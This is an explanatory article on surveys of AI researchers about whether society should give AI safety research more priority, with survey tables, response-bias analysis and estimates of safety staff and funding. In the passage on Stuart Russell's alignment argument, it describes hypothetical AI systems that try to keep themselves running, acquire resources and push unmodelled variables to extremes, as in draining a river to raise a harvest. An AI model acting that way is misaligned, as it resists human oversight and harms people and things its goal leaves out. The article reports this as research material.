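# More AI Safety Research or the Same Amount: Why AI Researchers Disagree

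## What researchers are asked, and what "more" and "steady" mean

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, while capability research aims mainly to make them able to do more. AI researchers disagree about whether society should put more into safety research than it does now or keep the effort about the same. A series of surveys called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI has measured that disagreement since 2016. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the series with collaborators elsewhere. The organisers write to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024), answers questions about the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

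The survey organisers ask respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. The options are "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" and "much more". The wording appears in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and stayed the same in 2022 and 2023. About half of the respondents wanted more in 2016. Most of those who didn't want more in 2016 and 2022 chose "about the same". In the 2024 round, published only in September 2026, 72 percent wanted more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

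### What counts as AI safety research

Before asking the question, the organisers define AI safety research to include any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. In a parenthesis, they exclude any risk reduction that better capabilities would have brought anyway. For example, training a driving system to recognise cyclists more reliably is still capability research, even though the system will hit fewer of them.

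Whether work counts as AI safety research therefore depends on the researcher's purpose, and the same technique can count in one project but not in another. The organisers give four examples. The first is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model to explain its behaviour, which they include only when the researcher wants safer and more robust systems. The second is research on long-term existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The third is formal verification, in which researchers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The fourth is policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI, which fits the definition poorly because a study of how to spread the gains from AI widely need not reduce any risk.

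In 2023, half of the respondents to this question saw a fifth example, on methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found no significant difference between the two groups' answers (p = 0.564) and pooled them, which gave 1,329 respondents. Respondents may already have counted work on bias as safety research, or they may have reacted to the phrase "AI safety research" and paid little attention to the examples under it, but the comparison cannot show which. In the second case, the careful definition affected their answers less than it seems to.

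AI safety research is a wide field. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, divides the technical side into 105 sub-areas under 20 headings, not counting policy research. The worries that might lead someone to want more research also vary. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed version of the study of the 2023 round, report that more respondents saw grounds for serious concern in AI-generated false information than in a powerful system with badly set goals. Two people who both choose "more" may therefore want to fund research programmes with almost nothing in common.

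Framing matters, as a narrower question in the same survey shows. It was about alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The organisers gave some respondents a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked how valuable it is to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI. Most respondents in 2023 thought the problem important but did not in general rate work on it as more valuable than work on other problems. In 2016 a majority had rated it less valuable, as the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) show. These answers can be consistent with wide support for more safety research, because someone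 can want it to grow from one percent of the field to two and still think that the average problem in computer vision or robotics deserves as much work as alignment does.

### A baseline that moves

Respondents compare the priority they want for safety research with its present level, which changes from one round to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people worked on AI safety in 2016 and 400 in 2023. A respondent who chose "about the same" in both years endorsed a field of 100 people in 2016 and 400 in 2023. Another, who always thought 300 was the right number, would have chosen "more" or "much more" in 2016 and "less" in 2023 without changing her mind. The real field also grew between those years, so the same answer in both rounds refers to different amounts of research.

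The steady answer can be read as one constant opinion if priority means safety's share of AI researchers. If the 100 safety researchers of 2016 worked among 10,000 AI researchers and the 400 of 2023 among 40,000, the share was one percent both times. If the field had instead grown to 100,000, safety research would have quadrupled in size while its share fell to 0.4 percent, and a respondent who thinks in shares could reasonably say that society had come to prioritize it less. The organisers do not say which reading they intend.

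This affects how to interpret the rise in support since 2016. If the field is growing, even a constant share of people asking for "more" implies that the amounts they have in mind are growing, and a rising share implies it more strongly. But this holds only if respondents noticed the growth. Nobody tells them how many people work on AI safety or what it costs, so each compares the level they want with their own guess about the current one. They can hardly have missed the rise in public attention, though, which is part of that current level. Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe 2023 as the year of GPT-4, of two widely signed open letters on AI risk and of the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Yet the share asking for more hardly changed between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Either respondents raised their idea of the right level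 as attention rose, or they weren't thinking of attention when they answered.

The answers also show only the direction of change respondents want, which isn't enough to set a budget. Ten percent more and ten times more both count as "more", and a respondent doesn't have to consider what would be cut to fund the increase, whether capability research, other sciences or other public spending.

### Attention, money, people and compute

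The same questionnaire is much more exact about capability research. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked respondents how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade under each of five conditions: half the researcher effort, half the funding, a smaller fall in the cost of computing hardware, less work on datasets, or half the progress in algorithms. For safety research, the organisers used only the verb "prioritize" and did not separate these kinds of input.

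The verb can mean giving something attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of American voters in a poll that July agreed with the same wording. A person can endorse the statement without wanting more money or researchers for the field, because it concerns how seriously governments and companies take the danger and does not mention research.

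Funders and legislatures can most directly change how much money the field receives, through grants, laboratory budgets and public programmes. That money produces research only if there are people to hire, and *Expert Survey* lists a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills among the field's problems, along with uncertainty about which directions reduce risk most for a given effort. A funder who doubles grants in a year when the number of trained researchers stays fixed may mostly raise salaries. Someone who measures priority by the number of people working on safety would look first to doctoral places, fellowships and mid-career moves out of capability research, and would expect results some years later.

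Compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models, is another separate matter. An outside academic can do theory or study small models cheaply, but testing whether a method still works on the most capable systems requires access to those systems and a great many chips to run them on. Frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, largely control both. A company could therefore hire more safety researchers and still leave them short of compute, if its product teams get priority on the hardware. A respondent who answers "more" may mean any or all of these.

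### The positions

The *expand position* is the view that AI safety research should get more priority than it has now. In the survey, its holders are those who choose "more" or "much more". Many of them argue that work on the risks lags far behind work on capabilities, but the position itself commits them to little. Someone can hold it who thinks catastrophe very unlikely but still wants to make it less likely, and so can someone whose concern is discrimination in hiring software. It also doesn't imply wanting to slow AI down. Portfolio reports that respondents in the 2024 round split almost evenly between faster, slower and the current speed when asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic.

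The *steady position* is the view that AI safety research should keep about the priority it has now. Some who hold it think the serious dangers are distant, or expect ordinary engineering to deal with them as they arise. Others take the dangers seriously but think the present effort, or its present rate of growth, is adequate. The survey figures for "about the same" probably also include many people with no settled view, because the list of answers has no "don't know" and a busy respondent can easily pick the middle of the scale. In 2016 a third of respondents told Grace, Salvatier and colleagues that they had thought very little or only a little about when machines might outperform people at every task, and it is unknown how many of them had considered how large the safety field should be.

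People who hold a third view think the danger is great, often greater than most supporters of expansion do, but doubt that research is the bottleneck, meaning the input whose shortage limits progress so much that adding other inputs helps little. They think the shortage is elsewhere, for instance in companies' willingness to slow down or governments' power to make them. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, argued for taking a slowdown seriously in a December 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, reports growing alarm inside the AI industry and a struggle to turn the warnings into action. He makes no case about research budgets, but a reader who accepts his account may well conclude that agreement to act is scarcer than findings to act on. None of the five answers captures this view. Someone who holds it might choose "more" because extra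 research does no harm, or "about the same" because it would not help, and the tables would then count them with people whose opinions they reject.

Finally, a small group wants less safety research. They made up about one in eight respondents in 2016 and one in nine in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Their reasons are hard to determine. In 2016 the organisers asked only about a tenth of respondents, chosen at random, which considerations had shaped their answer to this question. Since 167 people answered it, there are at most about seventeen written explanations from supporters of all positions combined.

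### The quarrel before the first survey

The public argument began shortly before the survey. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks, published an open letter first circulated at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at the outset, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Russell, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. They recommended expanding research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial. A twelve-page companion document suggested technical research on how to check that a system meets its specification, how to make sure the specification is right, how to protect the system from attack, and how people can still correct a system they built wrongly. It also covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs, so its range was about as broad as the one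 the survey's organisers adopted the following year.

That breadth helped gather signatures from people who disagreed about the danger. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, signed although he thought one-sided press coverage of the risks was harming the field. In September 2016 he published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* in *MIT Technology Review*. Most of the senior AI researchers he had polled thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. But the poll was about dates, and someone who expects a dangerous technology in thirty years may still want work on its safety to start now.

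Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had also pointed to how far off the danger was in 2015. He told an audience that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The United States government took a milder position. MIRI, a Berkeley institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the administration's October 2016 report in its post *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The administration granted that prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence but held that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

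## What surveys of AI researchers found

The AI Impacts series is the longest record of AI researchers' views on how much priority safety research should get. In 2016 and 2022, the organisers wrote to people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023, they added three more conferences and a journal. To keep the questionnaire short, they showed most questions to only a random subset of respondents, which is why far fewer people answered the safety question than took part in the survey.

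| Round | People invited | Responses (rate) | Answers on safety priority | Much less | Less | About the same | More | Much more | More or much more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | 352 (21%) | 167 | 5% | 8% | 38% | 35% | 14% | 49% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of authors at the same two in 2021 | 738 (17%) | 263 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 35% | 33% | 69% |
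| October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | 1,329 | – | – | – | – | – | 70% |
| December 2024 | Recent authors at leading venues | 1,580 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 72% |

The 2016 and 2022 splits are those AI Impacts published with the 2022 results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues show the 2023 split only as a bar chart, and the 2024 row has only the total that Portfolio reported.

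### Where the growth came from

Between 2016 and 2022, the share answering "more" stayed at 35 percent, while "much more" rose from 14 to 33 percent and "about the same" fell from 38 to 20 percent. These are net changes between two different samples, so they don't show that researchers moved from "about the same" to "much more". It is just as likely that some moved from "about the same" to "more" while a similar number moved from "more" to "much more". Either way, support for more safety research grew in strength as well as size.

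Writers quote the 2016 total as 47, 48 or 49 percent. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues gave 48 percent in their report on that round, while AI Impacts and the 2025 journal article give 49. With 167 respondents, each person counts for 0.6 of a percentage point, so 78 or 79 supporters make 47 percent, 80 make 48, and 81 or 82 make 49. Rounding and small changes in how the organisers cleaned the data could easily produce all three figures. For 2022, AI Impacts gives 69 percent and the journal article gives 68, which is the sum of the rounded figures for "more" and "much more".

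These discrepancies are much smaller than the sampling error. If the respondents were a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for the 2016 figure, 6 for 2022 and 2.5 for 2023. The rise from 2016 to 2022 is far too large to be due to chance, although its true size could be between about 11 and 29 points. The later increases, from 69 to 70 and then to 72 percent, are too small to count as growth. Even if all 1,580 people in the 2024 round had answered the safety question, a two-point difference from 2023 would be within the margin of error.

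So support rose once, at some point between the summers of 2016 and 2022, and has been roughly level since. The rise came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the public alarm of 2023, so neither can have caused it. In 2019 another team, Baobao Zhang and colleagues, surveyed people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018 (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They invited 2,652 researchers, of whom 524 took part, and 68 percent wanted AI safety to have more priority. If that figure is comparable, it suggests that nearly all of the rise came within about three years of the first survey. But Zhang and colleagues used a different definition of AI safety, and AI Impacts warns that they reworded so many questions that much of their data can't be compared directly with its own.

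It is also unclear whether researchers changed their minds or the field's membership changed. The organisers contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,270 in 2022, the latter being only half of those eligible. The two conferences had grown about fivefold, so at most about a fifth of the people eligible in 2022 could have been in the 2016 pool. To separate the two explanations, AI Impacts planned a 2022 panel of people who had answered the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the same questions as before, but its 2022 results page does not report their answers.

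Growing fear of catastrophe does not explain the rise well. In each round, the organisers asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assigned probabilities totalling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability of the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean rose from 9 percent in 2016 to 14 percent in 2022 and returned to 9 percent in 2023, but support for more safety research did not fall that year. In the 2019 survey, the median was only 2 percent, yet the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety was about the same as in the later AI Impacts rounds.

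The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Respondents also came to see the alignment problem described by Stuart Russell as more important, more urgent and harder to solve. These changes are consistent with researchers becoming less confident that things will go well by themselves, but no more convinced that they will end in disaster.

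### An important problem that most would not put first

The questions about Russell's argument are the most revealing part of the survey, because respondents had to compare one kind of safety work with the other things AI researchers could be doing. They read a summary of the argument that made two claims. The first is that the goals people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. The second is that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at almost any task.

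Russell also gives a mathematical reason why a badly specified goal can do so much damage. If a system's objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a system that manages an irrigated farm might have the size of the harvest as its only objective. As long as each extra litre of water adds to the crop, the system has a reason to keep pumping until the river is dry. Someone who cared about the river would have had to include its level in the objective, and to think of everything else worth protecting as well.

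The answers AI Impacts received in 2022 are below. Value and difficulty are relative to other problems in AI.

| Importance | | Value of working on it today | | Difficulty | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | Much less valuable | 10% | Much easier | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | Less valuable | 30% | Easier | 9% |
| Moderately important | 24% | As valuable as other problems | 33% | As hard as other problems | 29% |
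| Very important | 37% | More valuable | 19% | Harder | 31% |
| Among the most important in the field | 21% | Much more valuable | 8% | Much harder | 26% |

Fifty-eight percent of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 27 percent thought work on it today was more valuable than work on other AI problems, and 40 percent thought it was less valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31 percent of respondents rated the problem that highly but did not think work on it today was more valuable than work on other AI problems. That would be more than half of those who rated it so highly.

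The pattern persisted in 2023, when 54 percent of respondents called the problem very important (41 percent) or among the most important (13 percent), and 57 percent thought it harder or much harder than other problems. Grace, Stewart and colleagues used only a chart to show how respondents rated the value of working on it today.

Several beliefs could produce this combination. Respondents may think that the problem concerns machines that don't exist yet, and that researchers will make faster progress once they can study those machines. In 2022 the respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence only by about 2060. A year later that date had moved thirteen years closer, to 2047, but the overall pattern of answers about Russell's problem was the same, which suggests that distance in time is not the whole explanation. The problem's difficulty may also matter.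 More than half thought it harder than other problems in the field, and a researcher can reasonably choose an important problem she expects to make progress on over a more important one she doesn't. Others may think that the rest of AI has many important problems too. Nobody asked respondents to explain their answers, so the relative weight of these beliefs is unknown.

These figures are also a reason for caution in interpreting the 70 percent. A large majority wants more research when the general question about priority leaves out other uses of the effort, but there is no majority when the organisers mention them. The two questions also differ in scope, since the first covers all research on AI risks and the second covers only alignment. Support for work on misuse or bias might fall less in a direct comparison, but no round of the series has asked the broad question while mentioning other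 uses of the effort.

### More safety research without slower AI

Wanting more safety research does not necessarily mean wanting to slow AI down. In 2023 the organisers asked what pace of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. According to Grace, Stewart and colleagues, about 35 percent chose slower progress (4.8 percent "much slower" and 29.9 percent "somewhat slower"), 26.9 percent chose the current speed, and about 38 percent chose faster progress (22.8 percent "somewhat faster" and 15.6 percent "much faster").

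Far more researchers wanted extra safety research than wanted slower AI progress. If both results hold for the whole field, at least half of the 70 percent who want more safety research would be content with the current speed of AI development or would like it to be faster. The true share is probably higher, because it would be as low as half only if everyone who wants slower progress also wants more safety research.

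Respondents had to assume that any change in the speed of AI progress would affect all projects equally. This removes the most common objection to slowing down, that careful projects would fall behind careless ones. Even so, only about one in twenty wanted much slower progress. But respondents were asked what would make them feel optimistic, and someone who would feel more optimistic if AI advanced more slowly may still oppose every practical way of slowing it.

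In 2023 the organisers also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. In the journal article, 11 percent answered "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent", slightly fewer than in 2022. Many researchers evidently think both that the public's fears come largely from misunderstanding and that society should put more effort into reducing the risks.

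### Who wants more

Little has been published on how answers to the safety question vary among researchers. The most direct analysis is *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone looking for ways to recruit AI safety researchers. It uses the public data from the 2022 round. Researchers who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence, or about its effects on society, were more likely to want safety research prioritized more and gave higher estimates of existential risk. Researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks than those with more experience and were generally more sympathetic to alignment research.

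Only 263 people answered the safety question in 2022, so a subgroup of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The author warns that the findings have not been rigorously analyzed and are meant only to indicate a direction. Some of the post's other comparisons also look unstable beside the larger 2023 sample. In the 2022 data, respondents who had gone to university in North America gave higher probabilities of a bad outcome than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. In 2023, respondents from Asian universities gave the highest median probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power, at 10 percent compared with 5 percent for the other two regions. Academics were significantly more worried about existential risk than industry researchers in 2022, but both groups had the same median in 2023.

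The 2023 data only mildly support the idea that young researchers worry more. Among all respondents, 58 percent put at least a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51 percent of those with at least ten years in their current field and 48 percent of those with at least twenty. The figure for people with more than 10,000 citations was 56 percent, almost the same as for all respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for the safety question, and it can't simply be inferred from these figures, because support for safety research doesn't closely track estimates of catastrophe.

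Concern is more clearly linked to prior thought, but the strength of the link is uncertain. In one table in the journal article, 71 percent of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34 percent of those who had thought about it little. Yet in the next table, the median for the same outcome is 5 percent both for those who had thought more and for those who had thought less. If the two tables define their groups in the same way, they can't both be right, because a group in which 71 percent answered above 10 percent can't have a median of 5 percent. The gap is smaller on the questions about extinction, with medians of 9 percent for those who had thought more and 5 percent for those who had thought less.

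Supporters of expansion may take this as a sign that studying the question leads people to share their concern. The organisers caution that the concern may come first, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. A survey taken at a single moment can't show which explanation is right. An experiment could, by giving randomly chosen researchers a day to study the question and comparing their answers with those of the rest.

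### One greatest worry

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and received 4,260 responses, more than any round of the AI Impacts series. When the team asked respondents which one thing about AI worried them most, 3 percent named existential risk. The team also criticised the design of the AI Impacts survey. The 3 percent figure is, at first sight, hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' 2023 results, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put at least a 10 percent chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction.

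Part of the difference arises because, when people may name only one worry, a danger that everyone ranks second scores zero. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79 percent. Authoritarian control of populations and dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, each had 73 percent. A powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh. If Grace and colleagues had asked for only the single greatest worry, existential risk would probably have scored low there too.

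That doesn't remove the tension completely. Someone who sincerely believes there is a one in ten chance of human extinction would presumably worry about it more than about fake videos. Perhaps people worry about what is already happening and leave remote dangers aside, however large. Many respondents may also have no such belief until a survey question puts the idea in front of them, and then write down a number that seems modest. A question about the greatest worry has the opposite weakness, because it can't distinguish a researcher who considers extinction impossible from one who thinks it fairly likely but worries more about something else.

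Other surveys show how much the answer depends on who is asked and what they are asked. In a 2022 survey of 327 language technology researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, 36 percent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The same year, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

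The 3 percent from University College London is not evidence against the 70 percent who want more safety research. The AI Impacts definition of safety research covers any risk, so someone who worries most about false information can consistently want more safety research. The London result does undermine using the 70 percent as a mandate for research on extinction in particular.

### How the wording moves the answers

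AI Impacts' experiments show that researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the organisers ask the question. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. These questions are logically equivalent, but the first produced a 50% chance after 17 years and the second only after 34. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks made an even larger difference, moving the forecast date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

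The extinction questions have a similar problem. In 2022, one group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median was 5 percent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people failed to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent, even though an outcome can't be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance, since the groups had only 149 and 162 members, or that the more specific story may have seemed more believable. But the medians were 5 and 10 percent again in 2023, with 1,321 and 661 respondents, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

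Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect may influence the AI researchers they surveyed, though they expect training in mathematics to make them somewhat less susceptible.

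Surveys have mostly not tested whether the safety question is equally sensitive to wording. Respondents say whether society should put more or less effort into safety rather than estimate a number, so the difficulty people have with small probabilities affects their answers less. The organisers tried one variation, adding an example about bias, and it made no difference. They have not tried neutral labels. Few people will readily tell a questioner that society should put less effort into "minimizing potential risks", so it would be useful to know how many researchers would ask for more if the same work were described by its methods, without the word "safety".

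The answers have been stable since 2022, which is slightly reassuring, because respondents who merely followed press coverage would be unlikely to answer so consistently. But if a question's wording inflates support, it will do so by about the same amount each time, so the trend is more reliable than the level of support in any one survey.

### Who answered

Between 15 and 21 percent of the researchers invited to the first three rounds took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues point out that this is normal for a survey of its kind. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent and led them to expect about 10 percent for a mailing of more than 20,000. A low rate doesn't bias the results if the people who don't respond hold similar views to those who do, but researchers who care about AI risk may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on the questions.

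AI Impacts answers this objection partly through how it recruits. In 2023 the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. Substantially more of the paid group replied, so they offered the money to everyone. Payment helps because it attracts people who have no interest in the subject. Only about 8 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 10 percent about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

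However, the emails linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could find out that the survey dealt with catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund AI safety research, funded the 2023 round. This is not evidence that the results were distorted, particularly as the organisers registered their analysis in advance and published the data. Still, a sceptical reader would give more weight to the same finding from a team with no connection to the field.

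The organisers also used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. Industry researchers' share of respondents was only 61 percent of their share of non-respondents, and for women the figure was 66 percent. The shortage of industry researchers is especially unfortunate because industry has most of the money and computing power. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average invited researcher. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. For 2023 the organisers mostly found little connection between such characteristics and forecasts of when machines would surpass people and how that would turn out. They did not report a similar check for the safety question.

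People who started the questionnaire but didn't finish it are a smaller concern. In 2023, an average of 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it, and 95 percent of respondents reached the end, compared with only 73 percent in 2022. If the safety questions came near the end of the 2022 questionnaire, as they did in 2016, the 2022 figure may give more weight to people who had the patience or interest to continue.

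In 2023, 15 percent of the researchers the invitation reached responded, and 70 percent of those who saw the question about safety research wanted more of it. Supporters would be a minority of everyone invited only if fewer than about 46 percent of non-respondents wanted more, a gap of some 24 points between the two groups. A gap that large is possible, but the groups are similar in most of the ways anyone has measured, and nothing in those comparisons suggests it. A smaller gap is quite plausible and would matter to anyone who wants an exact figure. If 60 percent of non-respondents wanted more, for example, the figure for everyone invited would be about 62 percent.

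### The missing reasons

The share of respondents who answered "about the same" fell from 38 percent in 2016 to 20 percent in 2022. Little is known about why respondents chose this answer. Apart from the few written comments that the organisers collected in 2016, no published survey of AI researchers appears to have asked for their reasons.

Interviews suggest some possible explanations. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed almost 100 AI researchers about safety, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises the results. Some thought the alignment problem was real, some thought it would matter only in the distant future, and some did not find it credible at all. Several who took it seriously felt unqualified to work on it or wanted to see more published literature first. Only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment. A researcher who has never heard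 of the field may answer "about the same" only because she has no objection to the way things are.

However, Gates asked about alignment, not about how much effort society should put into safety research as a whole, so the interviews can't show how common each reason is among people who want that effort to stay the same. A survey could find out by asking only those who choose "about the same" one more question, which would list the usual reasons for that answer and include an option for people who don't know how large the present effort is. People with different reasons would need different evidence to change their minds.

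## How much money, staff and computing power safety research has

Respondents who answer "about the same" endorse the present level of safety research, but the survey's organisers don't tell them what that level is. Outsiders have tried to estimate it from people, money, papers and computing power. Their estimates of safety's share range from a few hundredths of one percent to about 8 percent, depending on what they count and what total they divide it by.

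### People

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employ to make AI safe. The companies declined to say, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to work it out from public sources. According to the column, which Mint carried, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety, or about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

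Glass.ai's software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online material for staff doing safety-related work. Many technical employees have the title "member of technical staff", which could describe an alignment researcher or someone who speeds up training runs. To avoid missing too many people, Glass.ai included those with generic titles who might work on safety, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It also counted people working on security and on keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health. The total of 373 therefore probably includes people who do no research, and it leaves out researchers whose work isn't mentioned online.

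OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was spread across its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company was a material understatement. This is plausible, since an engineer who prepares training data may spend a day a week removing instructions for making pathogens without having a safety job title. But the figure could also be too high, because some of the 119 presumably spend part of their time making Claude, Anthropic's model, a better product. Checking the figure would require records of how staff divide their time, which the companies haven't released.

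The 3.4 percent is also a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If, say, 4,000 of the 11,000 worked on building models, the 373 safety staff would equal about 9 percent of that group. If Glass.ai had found only a third of the true number, safety staff would make up about 10 percent of the whole workforce. In either case, safety would still be a small part of what the companies do, but larger than the rounding error the columnist describes.

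The companies are growing so fast that any such count soon goes out of date. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months. If those twelve months ended in September, Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees, so the 119 people found in March may now be a much smaller fraction of its staff, unless its safety teams have grown as quickly.

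A public tally from September 2025 lists 68 active organisations doing technical safety research, with the equivalent of 620 full-time staff, and 45 working on policy, governance or advocacy, with the equivalent of 489. Excluding staff listed under the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta leaves about 1,000 across both groups. The tally's compiler had put the whole field at about 400 in 2022.

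The compiler used an AI search tool to help find organisations, then looked at their websites and estimated how many people worked on safety at each. The estimates are uneven. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10 people, but someone who works there counted about 18. A Cambridge research centre is listed with 25, but one of its researchers thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. One organisation is listed twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. Many Chinese groups are missing. The largest group left out is probably university researchers who work on safety but do not belong to an organisation that uses the word "safety".

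This tally and Glass.ai's overlap at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which gives some idea of how much the method matters. This tally has 105 people at the three companies, 40 of them at Anthropic, while Glass.ai found 119 at Anthropic alone. Hiring in the six months between the two counts may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety work.

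Even if both counts were exact, they would be a poor guide to what the research achieves. The columnist points out that a core team of roughly a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of its work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. The columnist uses the example to show how much publicity companies get from small humanitarian projects. It also shows that a dozen people with enough computing power can solve a problem that a whole field had failed to solve, so a low headcount doesn't prove that the effort is weak.

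### Money

Government spending is the easiest to establish because governments publish it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $90 million), according to a September 2026 column in Mint. Its American counterpart gets $10 million. The British government also gave the UK institute £240 million in 2025, which would last three to four years at the current rate of spending.

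The British figure suggests a problem with the staff tally, which lists 75 people at the institute. With that many staff, its budget would come to £880,000 per person, far more than a civil servant's salary. The institute likely has many more staff than the tally counts, and it likely also spends much of its money on computing, contracts and grants to others. Much of what it pays for is testing, and it is debatable whether a routine test of a finished model is research.

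Private grants are harder to add up, but the acknowledgements in published papers give some idea of who makes them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis of papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, found 120 safety papers that credited Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, with 10 papers and the Future of Life Institute with 8. A credit may stand for a few thousand dollars or several million, so these numbers show how concentrated the funding is but not how large it is.

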